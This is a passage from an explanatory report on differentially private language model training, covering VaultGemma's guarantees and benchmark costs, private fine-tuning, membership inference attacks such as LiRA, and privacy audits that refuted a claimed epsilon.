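These bounds hold for any algorithm and are probably far too loose for this one. Two copies rarely appear in the same batch, so seven copies behave much like one sequence that is sampled seven times as often. A direct calculation for seven copies would probably give an ε well below 14, but Google's stated guarantee covers only one copy.

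The limit of seven also covers only the copies that Google's own sampling produced, and a press release or a leaked list of addresses may already appear on hundreds of websites. Sinha and McKenna (2025) acknowledge this in a blog post also titled *VaultGemma*. They write that if a fact occurs in a single sequence, the model "essentially does not know that fact", but if many sequences contain it, the model will generally be able to provide it.

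### The cost in quality

Training adds noise to every weight. With a billion weights and a noise multiplier of 0.614, the noise added in one step has a length of about 19,000 C, where C is the clipping limit. The sum of the clipped gradients could be as long as 518,000 C if they all pointed the same way, but gradients from different texts mostly don't, so the useful signal is much weaker. Doubling the batch roughly doubles the part on which the gradients agree, while the noise stays nearly the same. Sinha and McKenna therefore recommend training a much smaller model, with much larger batches, than one would without privacy. Google shortened its sequences to 1,024 tokens partly to make such large batches feasible, and used 2,048 of its specialised chips.

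The resulting model is weak for its date. The technical report compares it with Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary Google model of the same size, and with the largest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. The scores are percentages of correct answers:

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | GPT-2 1.5B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing the sensible ending of a passage) | 39.1 | 47.9 | 61.0 |
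| ARC-Easy (school science questions) | 51.8 | 51.1 | 71.3 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder science questions) | 26.5 | 39.8 | 38.3 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge, no options given) | 11.2 | 6.0 | 39.8 |

Google says that privately trained models now match ordinary models from about five years earlier. That is fair on average, but on the harder science questions VaultGemma barely beats random guessing among four options.

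Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, asked several models to write encyclopaedia articles and used an automated checker to count the correct claims. On science topics, 39.5 per cent of VaultGemma's claims were correct, against 50.3 per cent for Gemma 2 2B, which Google trained on the same mixture of data. Gemma 2 2B has about twice as many weights as VaultGemma, but Gemma 3 1B, which lacks that size advantage, reached 50.4 per cent. GPT-2 did about as well as VaultGemma, although its training data predate all of the articles. Where VaultGemma lacked correct information, it often made false claims instead of leaving the information out.

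In a separate experiment, Ramesh and colleagues trained copies of GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional places. Without noise, a pretrained copy learned facts that appeared once in each of 15 passes through the data. With enough noise to bring ε to 13 or below, it failed to learn even facts that appeared 60 times per pass. These thresholds don't carry over to VaultGemma because the dataset was tiny, which makes private learning much harder. But in both cases, the noise that hides a private detail in one sequence also hides an obscure but harmless fact.

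According to Google's model card, VaultGemma was the largest open language model pretrained entirely with differential privacy when it came out. No larger one appears to have come out by December 2026, and Ramesh and colleagues still used VaultGemma as their example of private pretraining in September 2026.

### Two tests for memorised text

Google tested VaultGemma on about a million samples of its training text, giving it the first 50 tokens of each and checking whether it continued with the next 50, either exactly or with up to 10 per cent of the tokens wrong. Google found no memorised text, while every earlier Gemma model without privacy protection had memorised some.

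In the 2026 workshop paper *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi ran nearly the same test on passages that a model is more likely to memorise. They used about 14,500 passages from the Pile, a public collection of text for training language models. Each passage appeared there at least five times, and its first 50 tokens always had the same continuation. VaultGemma completed 7.6 per cent of them exactly, compared with 10.9 per cent for Gemma 2 2B and 10.7 per cent for Llama 3.2 1B, a Meta model of VaultGemma's size. With five attempts per passage, the figures rose to 9.8 per cent for VaultGemma and 13.6 per cent for Gemma 2 2B.

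Both results are consistent with the guarantee. A sample spread across Google's data mostly contains sequences that occur once or a few times, which the guarantee protects. Diwan and colleagues looked for repeated text, which it protects weakly or not at all. Google's test also covered less than 0.01 per cent of the sequences. At the usual 95 per cent confidence, finding nothing in a million random samples is compatible with a rate of up to three in a million, or nearly 40,000 sequences in the full data.

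In one of their examples, VaultGemma was given the first half of a hash, a string of 40 random-looking characters that identifies a file, and produced the second half. A model that had never seen the hash would have about a 10⁻²⁴ chance of getting these 20 characters right. If the hash had occurred in only one sequence, the guarantee would allow at most e² times this chance plus δ, or about one in nine billion. So unless Google's guarantee is false, the hash must have occurred in several sequences.

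But Diwan and colleagues had no access to the training data, so they could not count how often their passages occur in it. A passage that appears five times in the Pile might appear a thousand times in Google's data, or never. Some of the completed passages may also be predictable enough for a model to finish without having seen them. The gap between 7.6 and 10.9 per cent cannot be attributed to the noise alone, since Gemma 2 2B is larger and Llama learned from different data.

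Their other experiment is weaker evidence. They sent VaultGemma 200 prompts such as "You can call" followed by a common first name, and web searches confirmed that two of the answers described real people. They acknowledge that this doesn't demonstrate memorisation. The prompts combined only six templates with ten names, and the settings always produced the same answer to the same prompt, so the 200 queries gave at most 60 different answers. A common name attached to a large employer will also sometimes match a real person by chance.

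### Protection for everything on one device

Sinha and McKenna write that user-level protection would be better when data clearly belong to particular users. Text from the web rarely comes with a record of which user it belongs to, but text typed on a phone does. In *Toward provably private learning from federated data*, Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026) describe how Google trains the models behind Gboard, its Android keyboard, with a whole device as the unit of protection.

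Google states the guarantee for its keyboard models in a different measure, ρ, which converts to the usual one by the formula ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ)). Its previous English model had ρ = 0.641 and the new one has 0.215, so at VaultGemma's δ, ε fell from about 8.3 to about 4.7. Both figures are larger than VaultGemma's 2, but they cover everything a device contributed to the training. VaultGemma's limit applies to each sequence, so somebody who wrote 100 of its sequences has a limit of 200. In a live test with 3.5 million devices in each group, people typed as fast with the new keyboard model as with the old one. However, the largest of these models has only 10 million weights, a hundredth of VaultGemma's number.

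The Gboard system also lets outsiders check the guarantee, which they could not do from the model's weights alone. Each phone encrypts its data so that only specific programs, running in protected areas of Google's processors, can decrypt it. Google lists these programs in a public log, where outsiders can check that they add the noise. The check depends on the security of the hardware, and Daly and colleagues acknowledge that current chips have known weaknesses. For VaultGemma, outsiders have to trust Google's description of the training run.

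Even protection per user doesn't cover a secret that appears in many users' data, such as Ada's phone number in her colleagues' emails. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) recounts an argument by Brown and colleagues that the ideal unit of protection would be the secret itself, so that removing every occurrence of it would make little difference to the trained model. To use this unit, developers would first have to know which pieces of text contain the same secret.

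### Private fine-tuning on an unprotected model

Most private training avoids the drawbacks of VaultGemma's approach by starting from a model already pretrained without privacy protection. Developers then use DP-SGD only to fine-tune the model, or train it further on a smaller dataset. On ImageNet, a standard test of recognising objects in photographs, private training from scratch reached about 39 per cent accuracy at ε = 8, while private fine-tuning reached 86.8 per cent at ε = 1 after ordinary pretraining on four billion images from the web.

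Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini (2022), in *Position*, start from these figures and argue that calling such a model private is misleading. The guarantee does not protect the pretraining data, and people often don't know what information about them is on the web or never agreed to its being there. If someone's details leaked, the developers could only tell them that they were not in the dataset the developers had chosen to protect.

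They also doubt that the method works as well as it seems to. In a popular test, researchers pretrain on ImageNet and privately fine-tune on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, but ImageNet already contains every kind of object in CIFAR-10. Hospital records resemble the web much less. One large pretrained model scored 59.6 per cent on a set of medical images, only slightly better than guessing. Finally, they object that large models need data centres, so users may have to send private text to a company to use a "private" model.

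VaultGemma's developers cite the first objection as a reason for protecting pretraining, and warn that private fine-tuning alone can create a false sense of security. But Google also supports private fine-tuning alone, which takes less compute. *Differentially private machine learning at scale with JAX-Privacy* (Balle and McKenna, 2025) presents the software behind VaultGemma as a tool for privately fine-tuning Google's ordinary Gemma models. The abstract of a Google talk, *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (2026), gives the threat model as extraction of "specific fine-tuning datasets". Protecting only the fine-tuning data is a legitimate goal for a hospital that cares only about its own records, as long as nobody presents it as a guarantee for the whole model.

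Private fine-tuning can also teach a model little. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model with six billion weights, on articles about AI products that had appeared after its training. Before fine-tuning, 32.9 per cent of the model's claims about the products were correct. Ordinary fine-tuning raised this to 37.7 per cent, but private fine-tuning gave 33.8 per cent at ε = 16 and 31.6 per cent at ε = 8. The loss is smaller on tasks that depend mainly on what the model already knows, though *DP-SelFT* (2026) still cites drops of several points on standard language tests.

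In tests, DP-SGD appears to protect the fine-tuning data themselves well. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, inserted email addresses and phone numbers into a fine-tuning dataset between 1 and 50 times each. They then prompted the models with the text that came before each address or number and checked whether that address or number appeared in the output. After ordinary fine-tuning, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B revealed at least half of the details that had occurred ten times. With clipping but no noise, details had to occur 50 times for Llama and 20 times for Gemma to reach that level. With DP-SGD at ε = 5, none of the four models tested revealed any of the details.

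VaultGemma was among the four, and it never revealed half of the details at any frequency, even after ordinary fine-tuning. Its guarantee doesn't cover data added later, so the more likely explanation is that it learns new details more slowly. Repeated details also stayed hidden with DP-SGD, but the evidence for this is experimental, because fifty copies at ε = 5 have a combined limit of ε = 250, which is too weak to rule anything out. Noor and colleagues tested attackers who can query the model, but not attackers who hold the weights.

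## Membership inference: an attack defined as a game

Some genetic studies publish only averages. For each of many positions in the genome, they report how common a variant is among patients with some disease. In 2008 Homer and colleagues showed that anyone who has a person's DNA can use these averages to work out whether that person was one of the patients, and so learn a diagnosis. *A Simple Presentation of Robust Membership Inference Attacks* (Gaucher, Linder and colleagues, 2026) begins its history of the field with this result.

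Researchers call this kind of attack membership inference, and they now use it mostly against trained models. Unlike Noor and colleagues, who prompted models for phone numbers, a membership attacker already has the record and wants to learn only whether it was in the training data. Differential privacy limits how much any output can depend on that fact, so the guarantee and the attack concern the same leak.

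### The game, line by line

Yeom and colleagues defined membership inference as a game in 2018. *Let the Privacy Games Begin!* (Salem, Cherubin and colleagues, 2023) uses their game as the starting point for comparing the many variants that followed. Suppose a hospital trains a model on n patient records.

1. The challenger draws n records at random from the population of possible patients. These are the training data.
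2. It tosses a fair coin.
3. If the coin lands heads, the challenger picks one of the training records at random. If it lands tails, the challenger draws a new record from the population.
4. It trains the model on the training data.
5. The attacker receives the record from step 3 and the model's weights. It also knows the learning algorithm, n and how common each kind of record is in the population. It wins if it guesses how the coin landed.

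Papers on machine learning privacy usually define the attacker's advantage as 2 × Pr[attacker wins] − 1, on a scale from 0 to 1. This equals the true positive rate (the share of members that the attacker calls members) minus the false positive rate (the share of non-members that it calls members).

In step 3, the new record may already be in the training data. Some later versions of the game prevent this by drawing the non-member only from records outside the training data, but Yeom and colleagues warned that this change lets an attacker win without looking at the model.

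Salem and colleagues give an example in which half of the population's records are identical, say blank forms, and the other half are all different. Any training set of reasonable size contains the blank form, so under the changed rule a non-member is practically never blank, while a member is blank half the time. An attacker who answers "member" only when it sees a blank form correctly identifies half of the members and almost all of the non-members. It wins 75 per cent of its games, an advantage of about 1/2, even if the model is a constant that contains no information about anybody. Under the original rule, the blank form is equally common among members and non-members, so the same attacker has no advantage.

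The original rule also has a drawback. In this example, even an attacker with a complete list of the training data could reach an advantage of only about 1/2, because it would learn nothing from a blank form. Salem and colleagues consider the choice between the rules minor in most settings, which is fair for records that rarely repeat.

### Choosing the record, the dataset and the access

Who chooses the record also affects what a result means. If the challenger draws it at random, the game measures the risk to a typical patient. An attacker who can choose will pick an outlier, such as a patient whose diagnosis the model could get right only by having trained on that record. A model can do well in the first version of the game and badly in the second.

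Ye, Maddi and colleagues (2021), in *Enhanced Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models*, compare four versions, which differ in what the challenger keeps the same when it plays the game many times:

| What stays the same in every round | What the result describes |
|---|---|
| Nothing | The learning algorithm, averaged over datasets and records |
| The training data and the trained model | One finished model, averaged over records |
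| The record | What the algorithm leaks about that record, averaged over the other data |
| The record and all the other data, chosen to make the attack easy | The algorithm's worst case, close to differential privacy |

A company that has already released a model will care most about the version of the game with a fixed model. But that version can't be used to state the goal that no attacker wins. Salem and colleagues point out that if a game's settings determine the right answer, one possible attacker has that answer written into it. With a fixed training set, that attacker is a program containing a list of the members. The fixed-model game can therefore be used to compare particular attacks on a model, but a guarantee against all attackers requires something about the data to be random.

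The attacker's access can also vary. A black-box attacker may see a probability for every label or only the most likely label, and the challenger can cap the number of queries. In some games, the attacker can contribute part of the training data. In others, the attacker guesses about all of one person's records together, which is easier than guessing about one record. Unlike the games for encryption, most of these games don't limit the attacker's computing power. White-box access may matter less than one would expect, because Sablayrolles and colleagues showed that, under mild assumptions, the best possible attack needs only the model's loss on the record. The loss is low when the model gives the correct answer a high probability.

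### Five games and the protections they imply

Salem and colleagues place membership inference among five games about training data:

| Game | What the attacker starts with | What it has to find |
|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | A record | Whether the record was in the training data |
| Attribute inference | Part of a record | The missing part, such as a diagnosis |
| Reconstruction | Every training record except one | The remaining record |
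| Differential privacy distinguishing | Two neighbouring datasets of its own choice | Which of them the algorithm used |
| Property inference | Two possible populations | Which of them the training data came from |

They then use reductions, as cryptographers do, to work out when protection in one game carries over to another. The distinguishing game gives the attacker the most power, because the attacker chooses all the data. Anyone who can win the membership game can win the distinguishing game with at least the same advantage, so an algorithm that resists distinguishing also resists membership inference. It also resists attribute inference, and it resists reconstruction if the missing record was hard to guess beforehand.

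If no attacker can infer membership with an advantage above some limit, the same limit applies to attribute inference. A limit on attribute inference also implies one on membership inference, but that limit is multiplied by the number of values the missing attribute can take. For example, blood group has eight common values, so if nobody can infer it with an advantage above 0.05, the limit for membership is 0.4.

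Protection against membership inference does not imply protection against reconstruction, even though reconstruction sounds harder. For example, suppose an algorithm publishes the exact total income of 10,000 people. The attacker in the membership game doesn't know the other incomes, and one person's income barely changes the total. The reconstruction attacker knows all the other incomes and can subtract them from the total to get the last person's exact income. Protection against reconstruction does formally imply protection against membership inference, but the limit on the attacker's success grows by a factor equal to the number of possible records, which makes it useless for real data.

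Protection against the other four games, even through differential privacy, does not imply protection against property inference. Suppose a hospital with a million records publishes its number of smokers with noise for ε = 1. The noise typically changes the count by one or two people. An attacker who wants to know whether the patients came from a population with 10 or 20 per cent smokers will see a figure near 100,000 or near 200,000, and so will virtually never be wrong.

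A company may want to keep such facts about its training data secret. Salem and colleagues mention a malware detector, where an attacker would benefit from learning about the test environment in which the developers collected their examples. Differential privacy doesn't guarantee that such facts stay hidden, so a developer who wants to hide them needs a separate goal.

### What epsilon allows an attacker

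For an (ε, δ)-differentially private algorithm, Humphries and colleagues proved that no attacker in the distinguishing game, and so none in the membership game, can have an advantage above

(e^ε − 1 + 2δ) / (e^ε + 1).

With δ close to 0, the limit on the advantage is 0.46 at ε = 1, 0.76 at ε = 2 and 0.999 at ε = 8. These limits mean winning 73, 88 and 99.97 per cent of games, the same percentages calculated earlier with Bayes' rule for a suspicion that starts at 50 per cent. Randomised response with ε = ln 3 reaches the limit exactly, since its answers are true three times out of four, which gives an advantage of 1/2.

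A limit on true positives follows directly from the definition of differential privacy, which holds for every set S of outputs. Let S be all the outputs on which the attacker would answer "member". The probability of S when the record is in the data is then the true positive rate (TPR), and its probability when the record is absent is the false positive rate (FPR), so

TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ.

Applying the definition to the outputs on which the attacker answers "not a member" gives another limit, TPR ≤ 1 − e^(−ε) × (1 − FPR − δ), which is the tighter one when ε is large. With δ close to 0, the smaller of the two comes to:

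| ε | Largest advantage | Most members caught at a 1% FPR | Most members caught at a 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.46 | 2.7% | 0.27% |
| 2 | 0.76 | 7.4% | 0.74% |
| 8 | 0.999 | 99.97% | 99.97% |

VaultGemma's ε of 2 means that an attacker who wrongly labels one non-member in a thousand as a member can correctly identify at most 0.74 per cent of the sequences that occurred once in training, even with the weights and unlimited computing power. At ε = 8, the guarantee would not rule out an almost perfect attack.

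### Why averages mislead

The table shows how ε limits the attacker's success, but a small advantage does not guarantee a small ε. The lottery that publishes one random record out of a million gives a distinguishing attacker an advantage of at most one in a million, although it exposes somebody every time.

An average score can hide the fact that an attacker identifies some members with certainty. In a test with 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, suppose one attacker is certain about 20 of the members and guesses at random on everyone else. It gets about 1,010 answers right, or 50.5 per cent. A second attacker has a 50.5 per cent chance of being right on each record and can't be sure about any of them. Both have an advantage of 0.01, but only the first has exposed anyone.

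Carlini, Chien and colleagues therefore argued in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021) that researchers should report the true positive rate at a very low false positive rate, such as 0.1 per cent. Most earlier attacks did badly by this measure. Yeom's simple attack labels an example a member whenever the model's loss on it falls below a threshold. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, it flagged 99 per cent of members and 44 per cent of non-members, according to figures collected by Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats* (2026).

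A low loss may just mean that the photograph is easy, and an easy photograph has a low loss whether or not the model trained on it. Carlini and colleagues corrected for this with the likelihood-ratio attack, known as LiRA. It works on one record at a time:

1. The attacker trains many models of the same kind as the target on random samples of similar data, so that some of these reference models train on the record and others don't.
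2. It measures each reference model's confidence on the record and fits one bell curve to the models that trained on it and another to the models that didn't.
3. It queries the target model on the record and compares the heights of the two curves at the resulting value.
4. It answers "member" if the ratio of the heights exceeds a threshold.

Shokri and colleagues introduced the idea of training imitations of the target in 2017, and the comparison of two distributions goes back to statistical work that followed Homer's paper. Combining these ideas made LiRA ten times more powerful than earlier attacks at low false positive rates. On CIFAR-10, it identified 2.2 per cent of the members while wrongly flagging one non-member in 100,000. The attack requires training dozens or hundreds of reference models.

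Even at a low false positive rate, many of the records an attack flags as members can be non-members if members are rare. On a set of shopping records, LiRA identified 4.1 per cent of members at a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent. If half of the candidates are members, 98 per cent of the records it flags are members. If one candidate in ten is a member, the figure falls to 82 per cent.

### Membership attacks on language models

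Training even one reference model takes a lot of computation when the target is a large language model, so researchers first tried attacks that use only the target's own output. Some of these attacks got good results, but the tests were faulty. The testers usually didn't know the training data, so they used text from before the model's cutoff date as members and text from after it as non-members. Das and colleagues showed in 2024 that programs with no access to the model could beat the published attacks on several of these tests, because newer texts mention newer events. In tests without such clues, most of the attacks were barely better than chance.

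A fair test needs members and non-members from the same source. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gets them from open models whose developers publish the training data and copies of the model saved partway through training. Text the model processed before a copy was saved serves as members, and text that came later in the same random order serves as non-members.

That left open whether the attacks were too weak or the models leaked too little. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 language models with 10 million to one billion weights to run LiRA properly. They measured success by AUC, the probability that a random member gets a higher score than a random non-member, which is 0.5 for guessing. With a normal amount of training data and one pass through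 it, the highest AUC was 0.699, for a model with 85 million weights, and the AUC for the largest model was 0.553.

More passes through the training data made the attack stronger. Two passes through half the data raised the attack's AUC on one model from 0.620 to 0.744, although the total amount of training was the same. The attack's verdicts on single texts could flip when Hayes and colleagues trained the target again with the data in a different order.

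They also checked whether the model can reproduce the texts that LiRA identifies as members. Of the 1,000 texts with the highest scores, 713 were members. For the easiest one to extract, an attacker would need about 230,000 attempts for a 90 per cent chance of getting its next 50 tokens. Membership inference and training data extraction are therefore different risks, and a test for one is a poor substitute for a test for the other.

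Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, came closest to playing the game with a real model. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the data, code and exact data order for its OLMo models, so the team could repeat the last 50 billion tokens of pretraining for OLMo 2 1B with some of the data replaced. They matched new documents in 7,814 pairs by source, length and difficulty, and tossed a coin to decide which document of each pair went into the training data. The institute's own model served as the reference. It had trained on the same data in the same order except for the replaced pieces, which made it a better reference than any real attacker could have.

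For documents inserted once, the AUC was 0.767, but at a false positive rate of 1 per cent, the standard comparison identified only 3.8 per cent of the members. If one candidate in ten were a member, about 70 per cent of the candidates it flagged as members would be non-members. A refined score identified 8.8 per cent of the members, and separate thresholds for each source raised that to 31.4 per cent. Attacks without a reference model performed close to chance.

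One exposure made each token of a document only about 2 per cent more probable on average, relative to the document's held-out partner. arXiv papers that the team never inserted became about 4 per cent more probable, because the model had trained on other arXiv papers. Anyone who compared the two models without matched pairs would have mistaken these papers for members.

However, small effects add up over many documents. With 13 matched pairs, Banaei and colleagues had an 80 per cent chance of detecting that a collection had been part of the training data, at a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm. Repetition also helps, and most documents that occurred four to eight times could be detected individually. *VaultGemma*'s guarantee is strongest for text that occurs once, which is also where ordinary training leaks least.

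### What a successful attack proves

Jebreel and colleagues conclude from results like these that membership inference is a weak threat and that developers often give up accuracy for protection they don't need. They review 13 well-known attacks on classifiers, which are models that assign labels, and argue that a serious attack must meet four conditions. It must work against a model that hasn't overfitted, meaning that the model is nearly as accurate on new data as on its training data. The model must also be accurate enough to be useful. At least 95 per cent of the attack's accusations must be correct when one candidate in ten is a member, and the attack must require only a practical amount of computation. None of the 13 attacks met all four conditions on any dataset. LiRA was usually precise enough, but it needs too many reference models, and the models it attacked were mostly overfitted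 or not accurate enough.

A separate re-test, *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026), supports the same conclusion. It reports that ordinary measures against overfitting removed much of LiRA's advantage without reducing the model's accuracy. The records LiRA flagged with the most confidence also changed between runs, although its overall ranking of records stayed informative.

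Jebreel and colleagues add an argument that would hold for any attack, which they call the membership paradox. If the training data cover only part of a population, the attacker can't be certain that the record belongs to the target rather than to somebody similar. If the data cover everyone, membership is not a secret. This argument is weaker than their experimental one because it assumes that the attacker knows only a few details that several people share. In Homer's case, the attacker had the target's DNA, which only an identical twin would share. The study covered a small part of the population, and membership still revealed a disease.

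The condition about computation may also not last. *Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks* (Lassila, Östman and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that matches or beats LiRA with much less computation. Gaucher and colleagues explain that, for some tasks, attacks work against every sufficiently accurate algorithm, however it adds noise. If a study publishes averages of a million independent measurements for 1,000 people, an attacker who knows the population's true averages can identify at least one participant unless the typical error in the published averages is about as large as the natural variation between people. That error is about 30 times the error from sampling 1,000 people. Their review leaves language models for later work.

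A novelist or a newspaper might use membership inference to try to prove that a company trained a model on its work. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, argue that such a proof needs a known false positive rate, and that nobody can know this rate for a commercial model. It is the probability that the attack would accuse the company if it had trained the same model without the work. To measure it, the accuser would have to know the rest of the training data and retrain the model many times.

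Zhang and colleagues examine three ways around this. Testing the attack on newer texts fails for the reason that Das and colleagues found. Comparing texts from just before and just after the cutoff date avoids this problem, but works only for texts from those few weeks, which the company may not have collected. The third way compares a published text with versions that the author never published. Zhang and colleagues object to it with a thought experiment in which J. K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random, so the books could equally have been about Leo Osborne. A model that had never trained on the novels would still assign a higher probability to the "Harry Potter" version, because it had trained on reviews, encyclopaedia articles and fan fiction.

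Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2025) offer a partial remedy in *Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control*. Their method can be added to existing attacks to limit the expected share of accusations that are false. It's hard to see how this limit could apply to a commercial model without a sample of suitable non-members, which Zhang and colleagues say nobody has. The OLMo results are a better reply, but only for open models. When Banaei and colleagues replaced their perfect reference with a model the institute had trained on the same data in a different order, the attack kept 92 per cent of its AUC advantage over chance. Anyone with the published recipe and enough computing power could train such a reference.

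Near-duplicates cause false positives even when retraining is possible. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, imagined an auditor who accuses a company in court, and the company responds by showing that the attack also flags records that merely resemble its training data. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, measured this effect on news articles, which many websites reprint with small changes. They trained 128 copies of a language model, varying whether the training data included particular articles and whether it included near-copies of them. They set LiRA's threshold for a false positive rate of 1 per cent, using models that had trained on neither the article nor its near-copies. When a model had trained on a near-copy but not the article itself, LiRA called the article a member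 99.7 per cent of the time.

Removing the closest copies before training didn't solve the problem, because the looser copies that remained still caused false accusations in more than 90 per cent of cases. Paraphrases that shared few words with the article had much less effect. However, Liu and colleagues could reliably tell whether a model had trained on some version of an article, with an AUC of 0.98. They recommend that auditors who can't rule out near-copies claim only this.

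The number of times a sentence appears in the training data also matters. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) treats membership in web data as a count rather than a yes or no. It compares two families of open models whose complete pretraining data are public, and tests whether the family trained on a sentence more often also gives it a higher probability. For sentences with fewer than about a thousand copies, the measured difference reflected the wording of the sentences rather than the training.

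Zhang and colleagues do accept some kinds of proof. A newspaper could hide a random nine-digit number in the code of each article's web page before publication. It could later rank all one billion possible numbers by the probability the model assigns them. If the model never trained on the article, the hidden number is equally likely to be anywhere in the ranking, so its chance of being among the top k is at most k in a billion. Counting a place in the top 1,000 as proof therefore gives a false positive rate of at most one in a million. Nobody has to retrain the model or know what else was in its training data, because the newspaper picked the number at random.

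They also accept watermarks, which hide a random pattern in the wording, and long passages that the model reproduces word for word, which it is unlikely to do by accident. The newspaper must add the hidden number before the company collects the page, so this method can't help authors whose books are already in circulation. A single exposure may also leave a trace too faint to detect, and a company that strips hidden text from web pages removes the number too.

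## Checking a claimed guarantee: a refuted claim and the NIST guidelines

A membership attack can also test a claimed privacy guarantee. If a learning algorithm has the ε its developers state, no attack on it can exceed the limits that ε implies, so an attack that does exceed them proves the claim false. In *Debugging Differential Privacy* (2022), Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues ran such a test, called a privacy audit, on published code for a training method named backpropagation clipping.

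The method's inventors had trained a model to recognise handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard set of 60,000 images. It reached 98.9 per cent accuracy with ε = 0.21 and δ = 10⁻⁵, which Tramèr and colleagues describe as 30 times better than the previous best result. At this ε, adding one image to the training data can make any outcome at most 1.23 times as likely, apart from the tiny allowance for δ. The audit had three steps:

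1. The team took a digit from outside the training data, gave it a wrong label and drew a checkerboard in one corner.
2. They trained 100,000 models on MNIST and another 100,000 on MNIST plus this one image.
3. They measured each model's loss on the odd image and answered "member" whenever the loss was below 2.64.

They answered "member" for 174 of the models that had never trained on the image. Under the stated guarantee, they should have given that answer for at most about 216 of the models that had trained on it, but they gave it for 4,922. Even with a generous allowance for sampling error, these counts show with confidence 1 − 10⁻¹⁰ that ε is above 2.79, more than 13 times the stated value.

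The cause was that the code divided by the batch size at the wrong step. The usual procedure clips each example's gradient to a length C and then divides the sum by the batch size. One example can therefore move the average by only C divided by the batch size, and a small amount of noise hides it. This code divided first and clipped afterwards, so one example could move the result by the full C. The code still added the amount of noise meant for the usual order, which was too small by a factor of the batch size, 4,096. Tramèr and colleagues knew of two earlier private training programs with very similar mistakes. The inventors acknowledged the error and began raising the noise to the correct level, which lowers the model's accuracy considerably.

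### From error rates to a lower bound

The auditors used the limit on true positives from the membership game, TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ, in reverse. Solving it for ε gives

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR).

An attack that correctly identifies 30 per cent of members while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of non-members implies an ε of at least ln 30, or about 3.4.

That figure assumes that the auditor knows both rates exactly, but the auditor has to estimate them from a limited number of trials. Suppose the auditor trains 100 models with the record and 100 without it, and the attack flags 30 of the first group and one of the second. The true positive rate could plausibly be as low as 21 per cent and the false positive rate as high as 5.4 per cent, so at 95 per cent confidence the audit shows only that ε is at least 1.4. With 10,000 models in each group and the same rates, the bound rises to about 3.2. If the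 auditor ignored this uncertainty, one true positive that occurred by chance and no false positives would seem to prove that ε is infinite.

Choosing the attack can also bias the result. Tramèr and colleagues tried 25 images and many thresholds before choosing one of each, and an image could have done well in those trials by chance. They therefore discarded all the models from the trials and trained new ones for the audit.

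A proof of differential privacy gives an upper bound on ε, and an audit gives a lower bound. If the lower bound is above the upper bound, the proof or the code must be wrong. If it is well below, the proof may be too cautious or the attack too weak, and the audit doesn't show which. Tramèr and colleagues point out that if their odd image had not exposed the error in the code, that would not have confirmed the guarantee, which has to hold for every possible image.

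### Audits with a single training run

The MNIST models were so small that the team could train two a minute on one graphics chip. Rejecting the stated ε with 99 per cent confidence would have taken only 1,000 models, or about eight hours. Nobody can train that many large language models for an audit. Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* that existing audits came close to the proven ε only under implausible worst-case assumptions and after thousands or millions of training runs.

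*Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski, 2023) describes a test that uses many records in one training run instead of many runs. The auditor prepares unusual examples, called canaries (1,000 of them, for example), and tosses a separate coin for each to decide whether it goes into the training data. After training, the auditor scores every canary, guesses "in" for the highest scores and "out" for the lowest, and declines to guess about the rest. If the algorithm is ε-differentially private with δ = 0, each guess is right with probability at most e^ε / (e^ε + 1), the same limit as for randomised response, so too many correct guesses refute the stated ε. For example, if 90 out of 100 guesses are correct, the auditor can conclude with 95 per cent confidence that ε is at least about 1.6.

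The method needed much less computation. But for a model trained on CIFAR-10 photographs with a proven limit of ε = 4, it gave a lower bound of only 1.8, even though the auditors could see every intermediate version of the weights.

One reason is that an audit with 100 correct guesses out of 100 shows only that ε is at least 3.5. It would need about 9,000 guesses without a mistake to show that ε is at least 8.

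Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett (2025), in *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?*, found three limits on one-run audits that better guessing cannot remove. First, an audit fails on the lottery that publishes one random record in full, because the auditor learns nothing about the other canaries and has to guess about many of them. Second, an algorithm that publishes all its data once in a thousand runs, and nothing otherwise, will almost certainly look harmless in a single run. Third, an audit can fail when an output mixes many records. If a program publishes only whether the number of canaries in its data is odd or even, someone who knows which of the others were included can work out the last one exactly. In the audit, coin tosses decide whether each canary is included, so the auditor can't work out any.

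Mixing is the main problem for DP-SGD because it adds up gradients from many examples. The standard remedy gives each canary its own coordinate in the gradient. In a small simulation with a proven ε of 2, this gave an average lower bound on ε of 0.49. Keinan and colleagues raised it to 0.62 by letting eight canaries share each coordinate, since the extra guesses raised the bound more than the added mixing lowered it.

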